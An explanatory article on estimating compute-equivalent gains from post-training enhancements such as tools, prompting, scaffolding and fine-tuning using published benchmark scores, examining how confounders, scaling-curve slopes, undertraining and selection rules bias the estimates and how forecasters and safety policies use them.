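# Estimating AI capability gains from published papers: confounded comparisons and the limits of the method

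## What is estimated, and why published papers are used

Researchers often use scores that other groups have published to estimate how much a technique, or a year of work, has improved AI systems, without training or testing any models themselves. Suppose one group reports that its model, enhanced with a new technique, answers 62% of the questions in a test correctly, and another group's paper reports 55% for a larger model without the technique. The researchers want to use these two results to estimate how much the technique helps.

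The technique may account for all seven points, but the two groups probably trained their models on different data, and the first group's data may have suited the test better. The second group may have trained its larger model poorly for its size. The first group may have put a few solved examples in front of each question, or let the model try ten times and kept the most common answer, while the second group asked once. The first group's training data may have included web pages containing some of the test questions. The first group may also have tried its technique on six tests and published only the two best results. By chance alone, two equally good models would differ by seven points or more on a 200-question test about one time in six, if their errors are independent. Differences between the groups can also hide part of the technique's benefit, as they would if the second group wrote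 the better prompt.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets different groups report results on the same test. The test set-up is how a group runs the benchmark: the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and budget the model gets, the software around the model and the scoring. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and outside estimates for GPT-4 (2023) are around 2 × 10²⁵.

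A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its initial training, such as a better prompt, access to a web browser, or fine-tuning (a short round of further training on selected data). The baseline is the model or method without the technique, against which researchers measure the gain. In the invented case, the only available baseline is another group's model, which causes most of the problems. A confounder is any difference between the two systems, other than the one under study, that also affects the score. One example is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

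The scaling curve relates training compute to benchmark score for one family of models. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points until the curve flattens near the top of the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits S-shaped curves of this kind to about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to find the score that the better models reach at a given compute.

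### The compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing techniques. A ten-point gain on competition mathematics problems and a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge quiz may reflect very different amounts of improvement, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as the common unit, because more of it raises scores across a wide range of tasks.

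Their measure works as follows. Take a model with training compute C and add the technique; it now reaches some score p*. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio of the two:

CEG = C′ / C

In their toy example, the enhanced model performs as well as a plain model with five times its training compute, so the gain is 5. In the invented case, suppose the larger model had five times the training compute of the enhanced one and still scored only 55%. A plain model would then need more than five times the compute to reach 62%, so the gain is above 5, provided that nothing else differs. Many published gains are lower bounds like this. An exact figure requires a scaling curve for the plain models.

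CEG counts only training compute, so a technique that takes a hundred times more compute to produce each answer can still have a high CEG. Each CEG is also specific to a benchmark, a family of models and a size of model. Toolformer, a model that researchers at Meta fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had CEGs ranging from 1 on translation, meaning no improvement, to above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions. A CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean that the system has improved as much overall as it would with five times the training compute, because more training would help with nearly everything, whereas a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

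Training compute has become a less dependable measure of capability since 2023. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the initial training run) made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on training with machine-generated data, distillation (teaching a small model from the outputs of a large one) and extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same pre-training compute can now differ considerably in capability, and anyone who computes a CEG for recent models has to decide which operations to count in C.

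### One technique's gain and the field's yearly rate

A compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement from one technique. Forecasters often want to know the rate of software progress across the whole field instead. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. Much of the literature calls it algorithmic progress. At a rate of 3× per year, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

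The two quantities need different data. To estimate the gain from a technique, a researcher needs scores with and without it, ideally from one family of models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg used this approach in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first model with reasoning training, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. To estimate a yearly rate, a researcher needs many models from different years, each with a release date, a measure of capability and a figure for training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses data of this kind. One of its methods, which follows the models with the best algorithms at each date, gives a rate of about 9× per year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

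A one-time gain and a yearly rate are easy to confuse, since both are given as multiples of training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho lists the gains that Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques, usually 5× to 30×, in the same table as yearly rates, several of which are around 3×. The figures do not conflict, because a gain of 20× is a single jump on a particular benchmark, while a rate of 3× per year describes how capability in general changes over time.

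Estimating a rate from these gains would require knowing how many useful techniques appear in a year, how widely each one helps, and what happens when developers combine them. Multiplying the separate gains would probably overestimate the total; Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to check. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Eli Lifland and Joel Becker tried to extend the 2023 results into a trend over time for SaferAI, a group that works on risk assessment. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the available data were insufficient and experiments were needed.

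The size of a technique's gain may also change with the amount of training compute, which is called scale dependence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the CEG from Davidson and colleagues but treats it as a function of compute. If a technique helps large models more than small ones, the measured gain can grow from year to year just because developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new.

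### Why researchers work from papers

Researchers can measure C′ directly by training the larger plain model and testing it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At the same price per operation, directly testing a claimed 20-fold gain at that size would cost about $1 billion. Researchers can run the experiment on much smaller models, but then they must assume that the gain carries over to large ones.

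Limited access is another obstacle, because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with one technique removed and usually do not know its training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), for example, Epoch AI's researchers thought it very likely that GPT-4.5 had used more, but acknowledged that the exact numbers were uncertain. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on published scores, often without the compute figures they need to interpret them.

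Using published papers also makes it practical to cover many techniques. Testing a dozen techniques directly would require a dozen experimental programmes, each with its own software and expertise, whereas the groups that invented the techniques have already published results for most of them. The argument for using papers is stronger still for yearly rates, because past models and their reported scores are the historical record.

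A literature-based estimate is computed from results that others have published, without new experiments. In a controlled experiment, by contrast, the researcher does a new run and varies only the technique under study. A researcher who relies on published results lacks this control and has to accept the baselines, test set-ups and benchmarks that the original groups chose.

### Who relies on the results

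Forecasters multiply such numbers together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with training compute growing about 4.5× per year, includes better training algorithms to reach more than 10× per year in "effective" compute, and then multiplies by a further 3 for post-training enhancements. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ho points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

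Anthropic's 2024 safety policy used the same factor of 3. In a footnote, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company multiplied 4.2 (compute), 2.8 (algorithms) and 3 (post-training) to get 35× per year, and set a threshold at two years of such progress within one year, or roughly 1,000×. With a post-training factor of 1.5, the yearly figure would have been about 18× and the threshold about 310×. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a threshold at double the usual rate of progress. Its example combines 3× growth in compute with a 3× improvement in algorithms, which gives 9× in a normal year and 81× in a year at double the rate.

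Evaluators have a more immediate use for estimates of single techniques. They test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, but users keep adding new tools and methods to it afterwards, and a developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability that evaluators consider dangerous. For example, an evaluator might count a task as passed at a lower success rate.

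Developers have adopted versions of the idea. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic asked whether a model would stay below its danger thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Judging what would be surprising requires a rough idea of how large ordinary advances are. METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, includes "appropriate safety margins" in its outline of a company safety framework. An estimate of typical gains is one of the few available guides to how wide such a margin should be.

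### The 2023 study

Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas published their survey in December 2023, nine months after the release of GPT-4. They worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, UC Berkeley, the research institute Epoch and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Earlier work on the sources of AI progress had dealt mostly with the initial training run. The four researchers wanted to know how much developers could improve a model afterwards, and at what cost. They sorted techniques for doing this into five types and analysed fourteen examples. The table gives one example of each type.

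| Type | Example | Estimated CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of producing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS: a program that has the model explore and revise many attempts | above 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80× |
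| Solution choice | Verification: a second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science and technology benchmarks, above 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the gains the researchers calculated were above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives the typical range as 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks", a necessary qualification because several techniques gave no improvement on some of the tests. At the other extreme, the researchers put the gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, above 3,900 based on human ratings of its answers, a measure they considered overly optimistic. The one-time cost of fine-tuning was typically below 1% of the cost of the original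 training. They concluded that many more actors could improve a frontier model than could afford to train one, and that rules applying only to large training runs would not cover those actors.

They ran no experiments. For each technique they took the scores from one paper, usually the one that had introduced it. In several cases, especially scaffolding, they found too little data to calculate a gain. They wrote that "we don't have high confidence in each individual CEG estimate", but held that together the estimates were informative about the typical benefit. That position is reasonable if the errors in the estimates are largely independent and fall on both sides of the truth. If most of the errors are upward, the typical figure is too high as well, however many techniques the survey covers.

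## Converting published scores into a compute-equivalent gain

Papers often give the enhanced model's training compute, C, or enough detail to estimate it. They almost never give C′, the compute that a plain model would need for the same score, because nobody has trained a plain model that reaches exactly that score. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating the gain anyway:

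1. Choose a paper that tests the technique, and find each benchmark with scores for models with and without it.
2. On each benchmark, look for a smaller enhanced model that outperforms a larger plain model. The two should have the same architecture and training method if possible.
3. Divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. The result is a lower bound on the gain.
4. If the enhanced model falls slightly short of the larger one, use the ratio as a rough estimate. If the paper covers plain models of at least three sizes, another option is to fit a scaling curve and read C′ from it.
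5. If several pairs of models qualify, keep the highest gain.
6. Note any confounders that could make the estimate too high or too low.

They left out some benchmarks, such as those graded by a language model and those that measure fairness or safety instead of capability.

### A lower bound from one pair of models

Toolformer has about 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers at Meta built it from GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. In *Toolformer* (2023) they compared it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the tests was LAMA, in which the model completes a short statement with a missing fact, such as a date or a place. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on it, even though the researchers had switched off its Wikipedia search because the statements came from Wikipedia. It also beat GPT-3 on mathematics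 and date questions. The bound is therefore:

CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

This assumes that GPT-3 performs about as well as a scaled-up GPT-J would, although the two belong to different model families.

When a paper does not state the training compute, researchers can usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Meta trained its 66-billion-parameter OPT model on about 280 billion tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OPT was the largest model that Toolformer beat on question-answering benchmarks, so the bound on Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain there is only about 7.

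The bound does not depend on the margin of the win. Toolformer would have a bound of 20 whether it beat GPT-3 by one point or by thirty, and the bound could not have been higher because the comparison included no larger model. Many of the figures in the 2023 survey are ratios between the sizes of models in one family. Google trained its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a comparison within that family can only give a bound of about 8, 9 or 67. The bounds of 26 for few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) and for verification are both the ratio between two sizes of GPT-3. The typical range of 5 to 30 therefore partly reflects how far apart in size developers made their models.

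### Keeping the highest gain

With exact scores, it makes sense to keep the highest gain. If an enhanced model beats plain models with 3, 10 and 30 times its compute, all three numbers are valid lower bounds on its gain, and 30 is the most informative.

Real scores contain random error, so the rule favours lucky results. Suppose the true gain is 5, and a plain model with ten times the compute is really three points better than the enhanced model. If both score around 50% on a 200-question test, the enhanced model will score higher about 27% of the time, giving a false bound of 10. With four such comparisons and independent errors, the chance of at least one false bound is about 72%, and the rule keeps it. The rule also tends to select the most favourable model size if the technique helps some sizes more than others.

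Davidson and colleagues made four exceptions. If a paper had several plain baselines, they used the best one, which lowers the gain. They discarded pairs in which the smaller model also benefited from a second technique. If a paper used several amounts of fine-tuning data, they took the largest, since they were more interested in capable models. If different settings gave the same gain, they picked one arbitrarily.

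The first two exceptions protect against weak comparisons but not against random error. Choosing the highest result turns that error into an upward bias, which averaging over many techniques does not remove. Lower bounds also err in the opposite direction, because the true gain may be far above the bound. The published scores do not show which error is larger.

### Reading the gain from a scaling curve

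A fitted curve gives an estimate instead of a bound. In the simplest version, the score of plain models rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a technique adds Δ points, a plain model would need Δ/b tenfold increases to match it:

CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

The slope b is in the exponent, so a small error in it can change the answer considerably. The size of the change depends on how large Δ is compared with b, as two calculations from the survey show.

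The first concerns the verifier, a separate model that picks the best of many candidate answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training it. Outcome supervision uses feedback on whether the whole solution is correct, while process supervision uses feedback on each step. The OpenAI researchers ran the experiment with models based on GPT-4 and with small models that had about 200 times less pre-training compute.

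At the small scale, process supervision scored about 8 points higher than outcome supervision. Davidson and colleagues converted this into compute using the outcome-supervised results, which were 52% for the small models and 72% for the large ones. The large models used 200× as much compute and scored 20 points higher, so an 8-point improvement is a compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

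The 8-point difference is between small verifiers that differed only in the type of supervision. The 20-point difference is less reliable because Lightman and colleagues trained the large and small verifiers on different data and used a larger model to write the solutions in the large-scale experiment. If the different data accounted for 5 of the 20 points, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 17x instead of 8x. The small process-supervised verifier also learned from labels that the large one had produced, so its advantage depended partly on a model with 200 times its compute.

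The second calculation concerns LATS, the program that has a model explore and revise many attempts. The benchmark is HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct, a simpler method that alternates reasoning with searches, and 71% with the best version of LATS, a difference of 39 points.

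That paper had no HotpotQA scores for plain models of different sizes, so Davidson and colleagues took the slope from *FireAct* (2023). *FireAct* reported that, with a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and GPT-4 scored 37.2%, a difference of about 15 points. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either model, but outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 used about ten times as much. The gain is then 10^(39/15), or about 400. The researchers called this figure very uncertain because it relies on only two data points.

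*FireAct* also reports scores for both models with two other prompting methods, each of which implies a different slope. The table shows the gain at these slopes and at round-number slopes of 10 and 20.

| Points per tenfold compute | Source of the slope | Gain for 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | assumed | about 7,900 |
| 10.6 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ReAct | about 4,800 |
| 15 | both with a plain prompt | about 400 |
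| 17 | both with chain of thought | about 200 |
| 20 | assumed | about 90 |

The ReAct slope arguably suits this comparison best, because ReAct is also the baseline for LATS, but it makes the gain twelve times larger. With the slope based on the plain prompt, the gain is about 400 if GPT-4 used 10 times the compute of GPT-3.5, but it would be about 66 if GPT-4 used 5 times the compute and about 2,400 if it used 20 times. Using the 63% score from the version of LATS built only on ReAct would reduce the gain from 400 to about 120.

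The verification estimate is more stable because its 8-point gain lies well within the 20-point range between the two plain models. The 39-point gain for LATS far exceeds the 15 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the calculation assumes that the line continues at the same slope. A 10% error in the slope changes the LATS figure by a factor of about 1.8 and the verification figure by only about 1.2. The appendix requires three model sizes, but both calculations use only two. A straight line fits any two data points, so they can't show whether the real relation is curved.

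Underestimating the slope changes the compute-equivalent gain more than overestimating it by the same amount. Compared with a slope of 15, a slope of 10 makes the LATS gain 20 times larger, while a slope of 20 makes it only about 4.5 times smaller. An average of many such estimates would therefore be too high even if the slopes were right on average. The median is less sensitive to this.

### When the curve is nearly flat

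The most extreme figures in the survey come from Minerva, which Google researchers made by fine-tuning PaLM on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports results for plain PaLM and Minerva at three sizes, with and without majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Three sizes of plain PaLM were enough for Davidson and colleagues to fit a line under their own rule. The table combines their gains with the slopes for plain PaLM, calculated from the published scores and the training compute listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

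| Benchmark | Plain PaLM: points per tenfold compute | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (secondary-school problems, many of them hard) | 4 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 3 | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29 | 5 | 6 |

These figures seem to suggest that the technique helped hundreds of times more on MATH than on GSM8K. In percentage points, however, it helped the smallest model almost equally on both. Fine-tuning raised its score from 1.5% to 14.1% on MATH and from 4.1% to 16.2% on GSM8K, about 12 points each time. The difference in the gains comes from the slopes. Larger plain models did much better on GSM8K, rising from 4.1% to 56.5%, but on MATH they only went from 1.5% to 8.8%. With a slope of 4 points, an improvement of 12 points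 counts as three tenfold increases in compute; with a slope of 29, it counts as less than half of one. (Refitting the line for the smallest model gives a gain of 2.4 for fine-tuning on GSM8K, instead of the published 5. The other seven figures in the table come out within about 11%.)

As the slope approaches zero, the gain grows without limit, even if the technique helps only slightly. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for that benchmark. They thought some of the Minerva figures were implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape.

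The results at other sizes support that suspicion. The same line gives a gain of about 1,600 for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, and about 500,000 for the 62-billion-parameter model. A technique could help larger models more, but a 300-fold difference between neighbouring sizes is hard to believe. More likely, plain PaLM was still on the flat lower part of an S-shaped curve. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on the hardest MATH problems rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute across a more recent set of models. At that slope, Minerva's 12.6-point improvement on MATH would equal a gain of about 5 or 6, not 1,700. The newer models come from many developers and used better training methods, so their slope does not apply directly to PaLM, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the result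 depends on which part of the curve the plain models cover.

The lower bound is much safer here because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1% on MATH, while the largest plain PaLM scored 8.8% with 67 times the compute of the smallest plain PaLM, so the gain from fine-tuning is above 67. The survey's summary gives this figure for fine-tuning alone, but it lists a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks for fine-tuning with majority voting. Although the second figure is written as a lower bound, it comes from the fitted lines, since comparing the models directly can't establish a bound higher than 67.

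Very high gains are likely to recur on benchmarks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of plain models with those that the better post-trained models reach at the same compute. The plain models came close on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fell far short on hard MATH problems and an instruction-following test. A survey that includes more mathematics benchmarks will therefore tend to find larger gains, even for the same techniques.

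Sometimes the curve slopes downwards. In a second appendix, Davidson and colleagues estimated the effect of chain-of-thought prompting from results for models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt. The prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the method gave a gain of 0.05, as if the prompt were as harmful as a 95% cut in training compute. The researchers called the estimate meaningless.

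### Tasks that no plain model can do

For some tasks C′ does not exist. A language model connected to laboratory equipment can synthesise a chemical, but a plain language model cannot, however much compute went into its training. The plain models all score zero, so no point on their curve matches the enhanced model's score. This is why Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain for many of the scaffolding techniques in their survey, including agents that play Minecraft. The typical figure therefore excludes some of the most useful techniques.

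Benchmarks can also mix questions that a plain model could answer with questions that it never could. A plain model has no access to today's date, for example, whereas Toolformer can look it up in a calendar. On a test with many questions like this, larger plain models might improve slowly and then stop. A straight line fitted to their early progress would still give a value for C′, even if no amount of training could reach the required score. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, but in 2023 there was little data for this.

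### Extra compute needed and compute saved

So far, the gain has been the extra compute a plain model needs to match the score of a model that uses the technique. Researchers can also start from the plain model and estimate how much compute the technique would save at the same score. The two results agree only if the technique saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Suppose a plain model scores 20% and an enhanced one scores 30% with the same compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain model's score and 15 to the enhanced model's. The plain model needs ten times the compute to reach 30%, so the extra-compute gain is 10. The enhanced model's score falls to 20% when its compute is cut by a factor of about 4.6, so the compute-saved gain is about 4.6.

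The first definition measures the distance between the curves at a score of 30%, and the second at 20%. The gain can depend on which score is used. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM at one level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level that takes more compute to reach. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls advances "compute-dependent" if they help little or even do harm at low compute but bring large benefits at high compute.

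Davidson and colleagues used the extra-compute definition, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses compute saved. Their figures are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both are called compute-equivalent gains. Someone assessing how capable an existing model could become needs the extra-compute definition, while a developer planning a cheaper training run needs the compute-saved definition. Stating the scale alongside the gain removes most of the ambiguity. For example, the best of several new designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) has a gain of 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

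### The same method applied to reasoning models

Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 for the reasoning training of o1. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and divided it by their compute estimate for GPT-4o.

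An S-shaped curve avoids some of the problems with Minerva, since it can be flat at the bottom and steeper in the middle. Fitting one still requires several models from the same family with known compute, and few families qualify. Epoch AI found too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, no compute estimates for Gemini and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family. Besides OpenAI's models, it could make an estimate only for Anthropic's Claude. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found gains between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10.

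Both comparisons rely on guesses about how the companies built their models. The Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch AI also compared GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model, but thought OpenAI might have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead. If the newer model had a better starting point, the method would wrongly attribute that improvement to reasoning training.

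The gain also includes the benefit of thinking for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens per answer as 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplied that output by 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared its scores with and without this mode and estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. A tenfold gain would then be the product of roughly 3× from each. A different limit on thinking time would give a different total, so the figure of 9 for o1 applies only to the setting the researchers tested.

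Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Developers improved their pre-training methods over the years in which the GPT models appeared, so some of the progress shown by the curve came from better methods rather than more compute. This makes the curve too steep and C′ too small. When the gain is high, C′ may also correspond to a model that nobody could build. Epoch AI notes that there is not enough text to train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than the largest current ones, and that machine-generated text would probably change the curve.

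The researchers described their estimates as highly uncertain but saw them as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. The evidence supports this modest conclusion better than it supports the figure of 9. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, although they showed little progress in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks use questions with easily checked answers, and reasoning training works best on such questions, so the average gain in everyday use may well be smaller.

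## Choosing models that can fairly be compared

Ideally, the enhanced model and the larger plain model have the same architecture, training data and post-training, and their developers have divided compute well between model size and amount of data. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that their examples rarely met this standard. The table shows whether each mismatch raises or lowers the estimate.

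| What differs | Estimated gain is too high if | Estimated gain is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | the enhanced model has the better design | the plain model has the better design |
| Training data | the enhanced model's data is cleaner or closer to the test | the plain model's data is cleaner or closer to the test |
| Split of compute between size and data | the developer of the plain model divided it badly | the developer of the enhanced model divided it badly |
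| Post-training | the enhanced model had other fine-tuning as well | the plain model had fine-tuning that the enhanced one lacks |

These errors probably overstate gains more often than they understate them, so they are unlikely to cancel out over many techniques. Groups that introduce a technique often apply it to a recent model, while the larger model in the comparison may be an older, well-known one such as GPT-3. The newer model usually has better data and a better design, which makes the technique's gain look larger than it is.

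Models of the same size can score very differently depending on their age. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, on hard MATH problems, the best models with 13 billion parameters score 3% among the earliest models in their data and 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate rises from 15% to 52%.

They also found that plain models with more training compute often score lower than plain models with less, particularly across families. Comparing two such models would produce a gain above 1 even though neither has the technique. Researchers comparing models from different families, such as Toolformer and GPT-3, can therefore first check whether the unmodified version of the smaller model already does as well as the larger one. If it does, the result can't be attributed to the technique.

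### Models with too little or too much data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their results imply a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

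Many earlier models were undertrained, meaning they had too little training data for their size. GPT-3 had about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher about 1, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, or 98 tokens per parameter for the smallest, 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest, PaLM-540B.

An undertrained model uses more compute than its score requires. If the larger plain model is undertrained, the estimates of C′ and the gain are both too high. The 2023 survey bases its gains for at least seven techniques, including few-shot prompting and verification, on comparisons with the largest GPT-3 or PaLM model. Averaging these gains does not remove the bias because they share it.

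The Chinchilla result gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Plain PaLM gained about 20 points on the science questions in MMLU for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Chinchilla's 7-point advantage corresponds to 10^(7/20), or about 2.2, times as much training compute. If GPT-3's training wasted compute to a similar degree, a bound of 26 should be closer to 12.

More recent models often have the opposite imbalance. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) cites models, Llama 3 in particular, trained on about ten times as many tokens as the rule recommends. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run. If researchers add a technique to one of these overtrained models and compare it with a larger model with a better balance of size and training tokens, C is too high and the estimated gain is too low.

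### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested prompts containing a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, against a baseline of similar examples with only the final answers. On two sets of math word problems, the written-out reasoning improved PaLM-62B more than moving to PaLM-540B did, and the ratio between the two sizes gives a gain of about 9. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the reasoning helped PaLM-8B more than moving to PaLM-540B did, which puts the gain above 67. The gains on several other benchmarks were smaller.

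Because PaLM-540B was undertrained, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using data on other models from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In that paper, Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, and tested assistant models of several sizes on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the plain scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters and estimated the gain for the 52-billion-parameter model. The table shows their results alongside the change in accuracy that Lanham and colleagues measured in a 175-billion-parameter model.

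| Benchmark | CEG at 52 billion parameters | Change at 175 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.05 | +15.3 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 2 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1.5 | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | +4.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.3 | +1.0 |
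| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1.2 | +3.8 |

The AQuA figure is meaningless because it comes from the downward-sloping curve. The HellaSwag figure is also doubtful, since the prompt lowered the larger model's accuracy. The prompt may have helped the smaller model, but the formula also gives a gain above 1 if the prompt and the extra size both lower the score.

Davidson and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower gains. Apart from AQuA, the second set of benchmarks involves less mathematical and symbolic reasoning, which is where chain of thought helps most. They also expected the second set of models to be less undertrained, because Lanham and colleagues published their paper well after the Chinchilla result.

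The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the tasks and the models changed together. To separate them, a researcher would need PaLM's results on the second set of benchmarks, or the newer models' results on the first. AQuA is the only benchmark in both papers, and the second estimate failed there. The prompts and fine-tuning also differed, and the figure of 9 comes from benchmarks where the technique worked especially well, whereas the second estimate covers all eight.

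Each paper does provide evidence that the task matters when the model stays the same. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K but barely helped, or even lowered scores, on problems that take a single step. Lanham and colleagues found an improvement of 15 points on AQuA but less than 5 points on every other benchmark.

Undertraining probably explains only part of the gap. It could explain the whole fall from 9 to 2 only if PaLM-540B performed like a well-trained model with less than a quarter of its compute. The rough factor of 2.2 from Chinchilla would only reduce the gain from 9 to about 4.

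The second estimate could also be too low. Lanham and colleagues did not say how much data their models were trained on, so Davidson and colleagues assumed the same amount for both sizes. Under that assumption, if the smaller model had the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, the larger one had only about 6. If the data instead grew in proportion to model size, the larger model used about 11 times the compute of the smaller one, not 3.4 times. Every gain would then have to be squared, and the range of 1.2 to 2 would become 1.4 to 4.

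### Gains that change with scale

Even a perfectly matched pair of models only gives the gain at one scale. Suppose that plain models gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a technique helps larger models more:

- At 10²² FLOP, the plain model scores 20% and the enhanced one 22%, so the gain is 10^(2/10), or about 1.6.
- At 10²⁴ FLOP, the plain model scores 40% and the enhanced one 50%, so the gain is 10^(10/10), or 10.

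Both figures are correct, but a researcher who applied the small model's gain to the large model would greatly underestimate the large model's gain. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM depended on scale in the same way.

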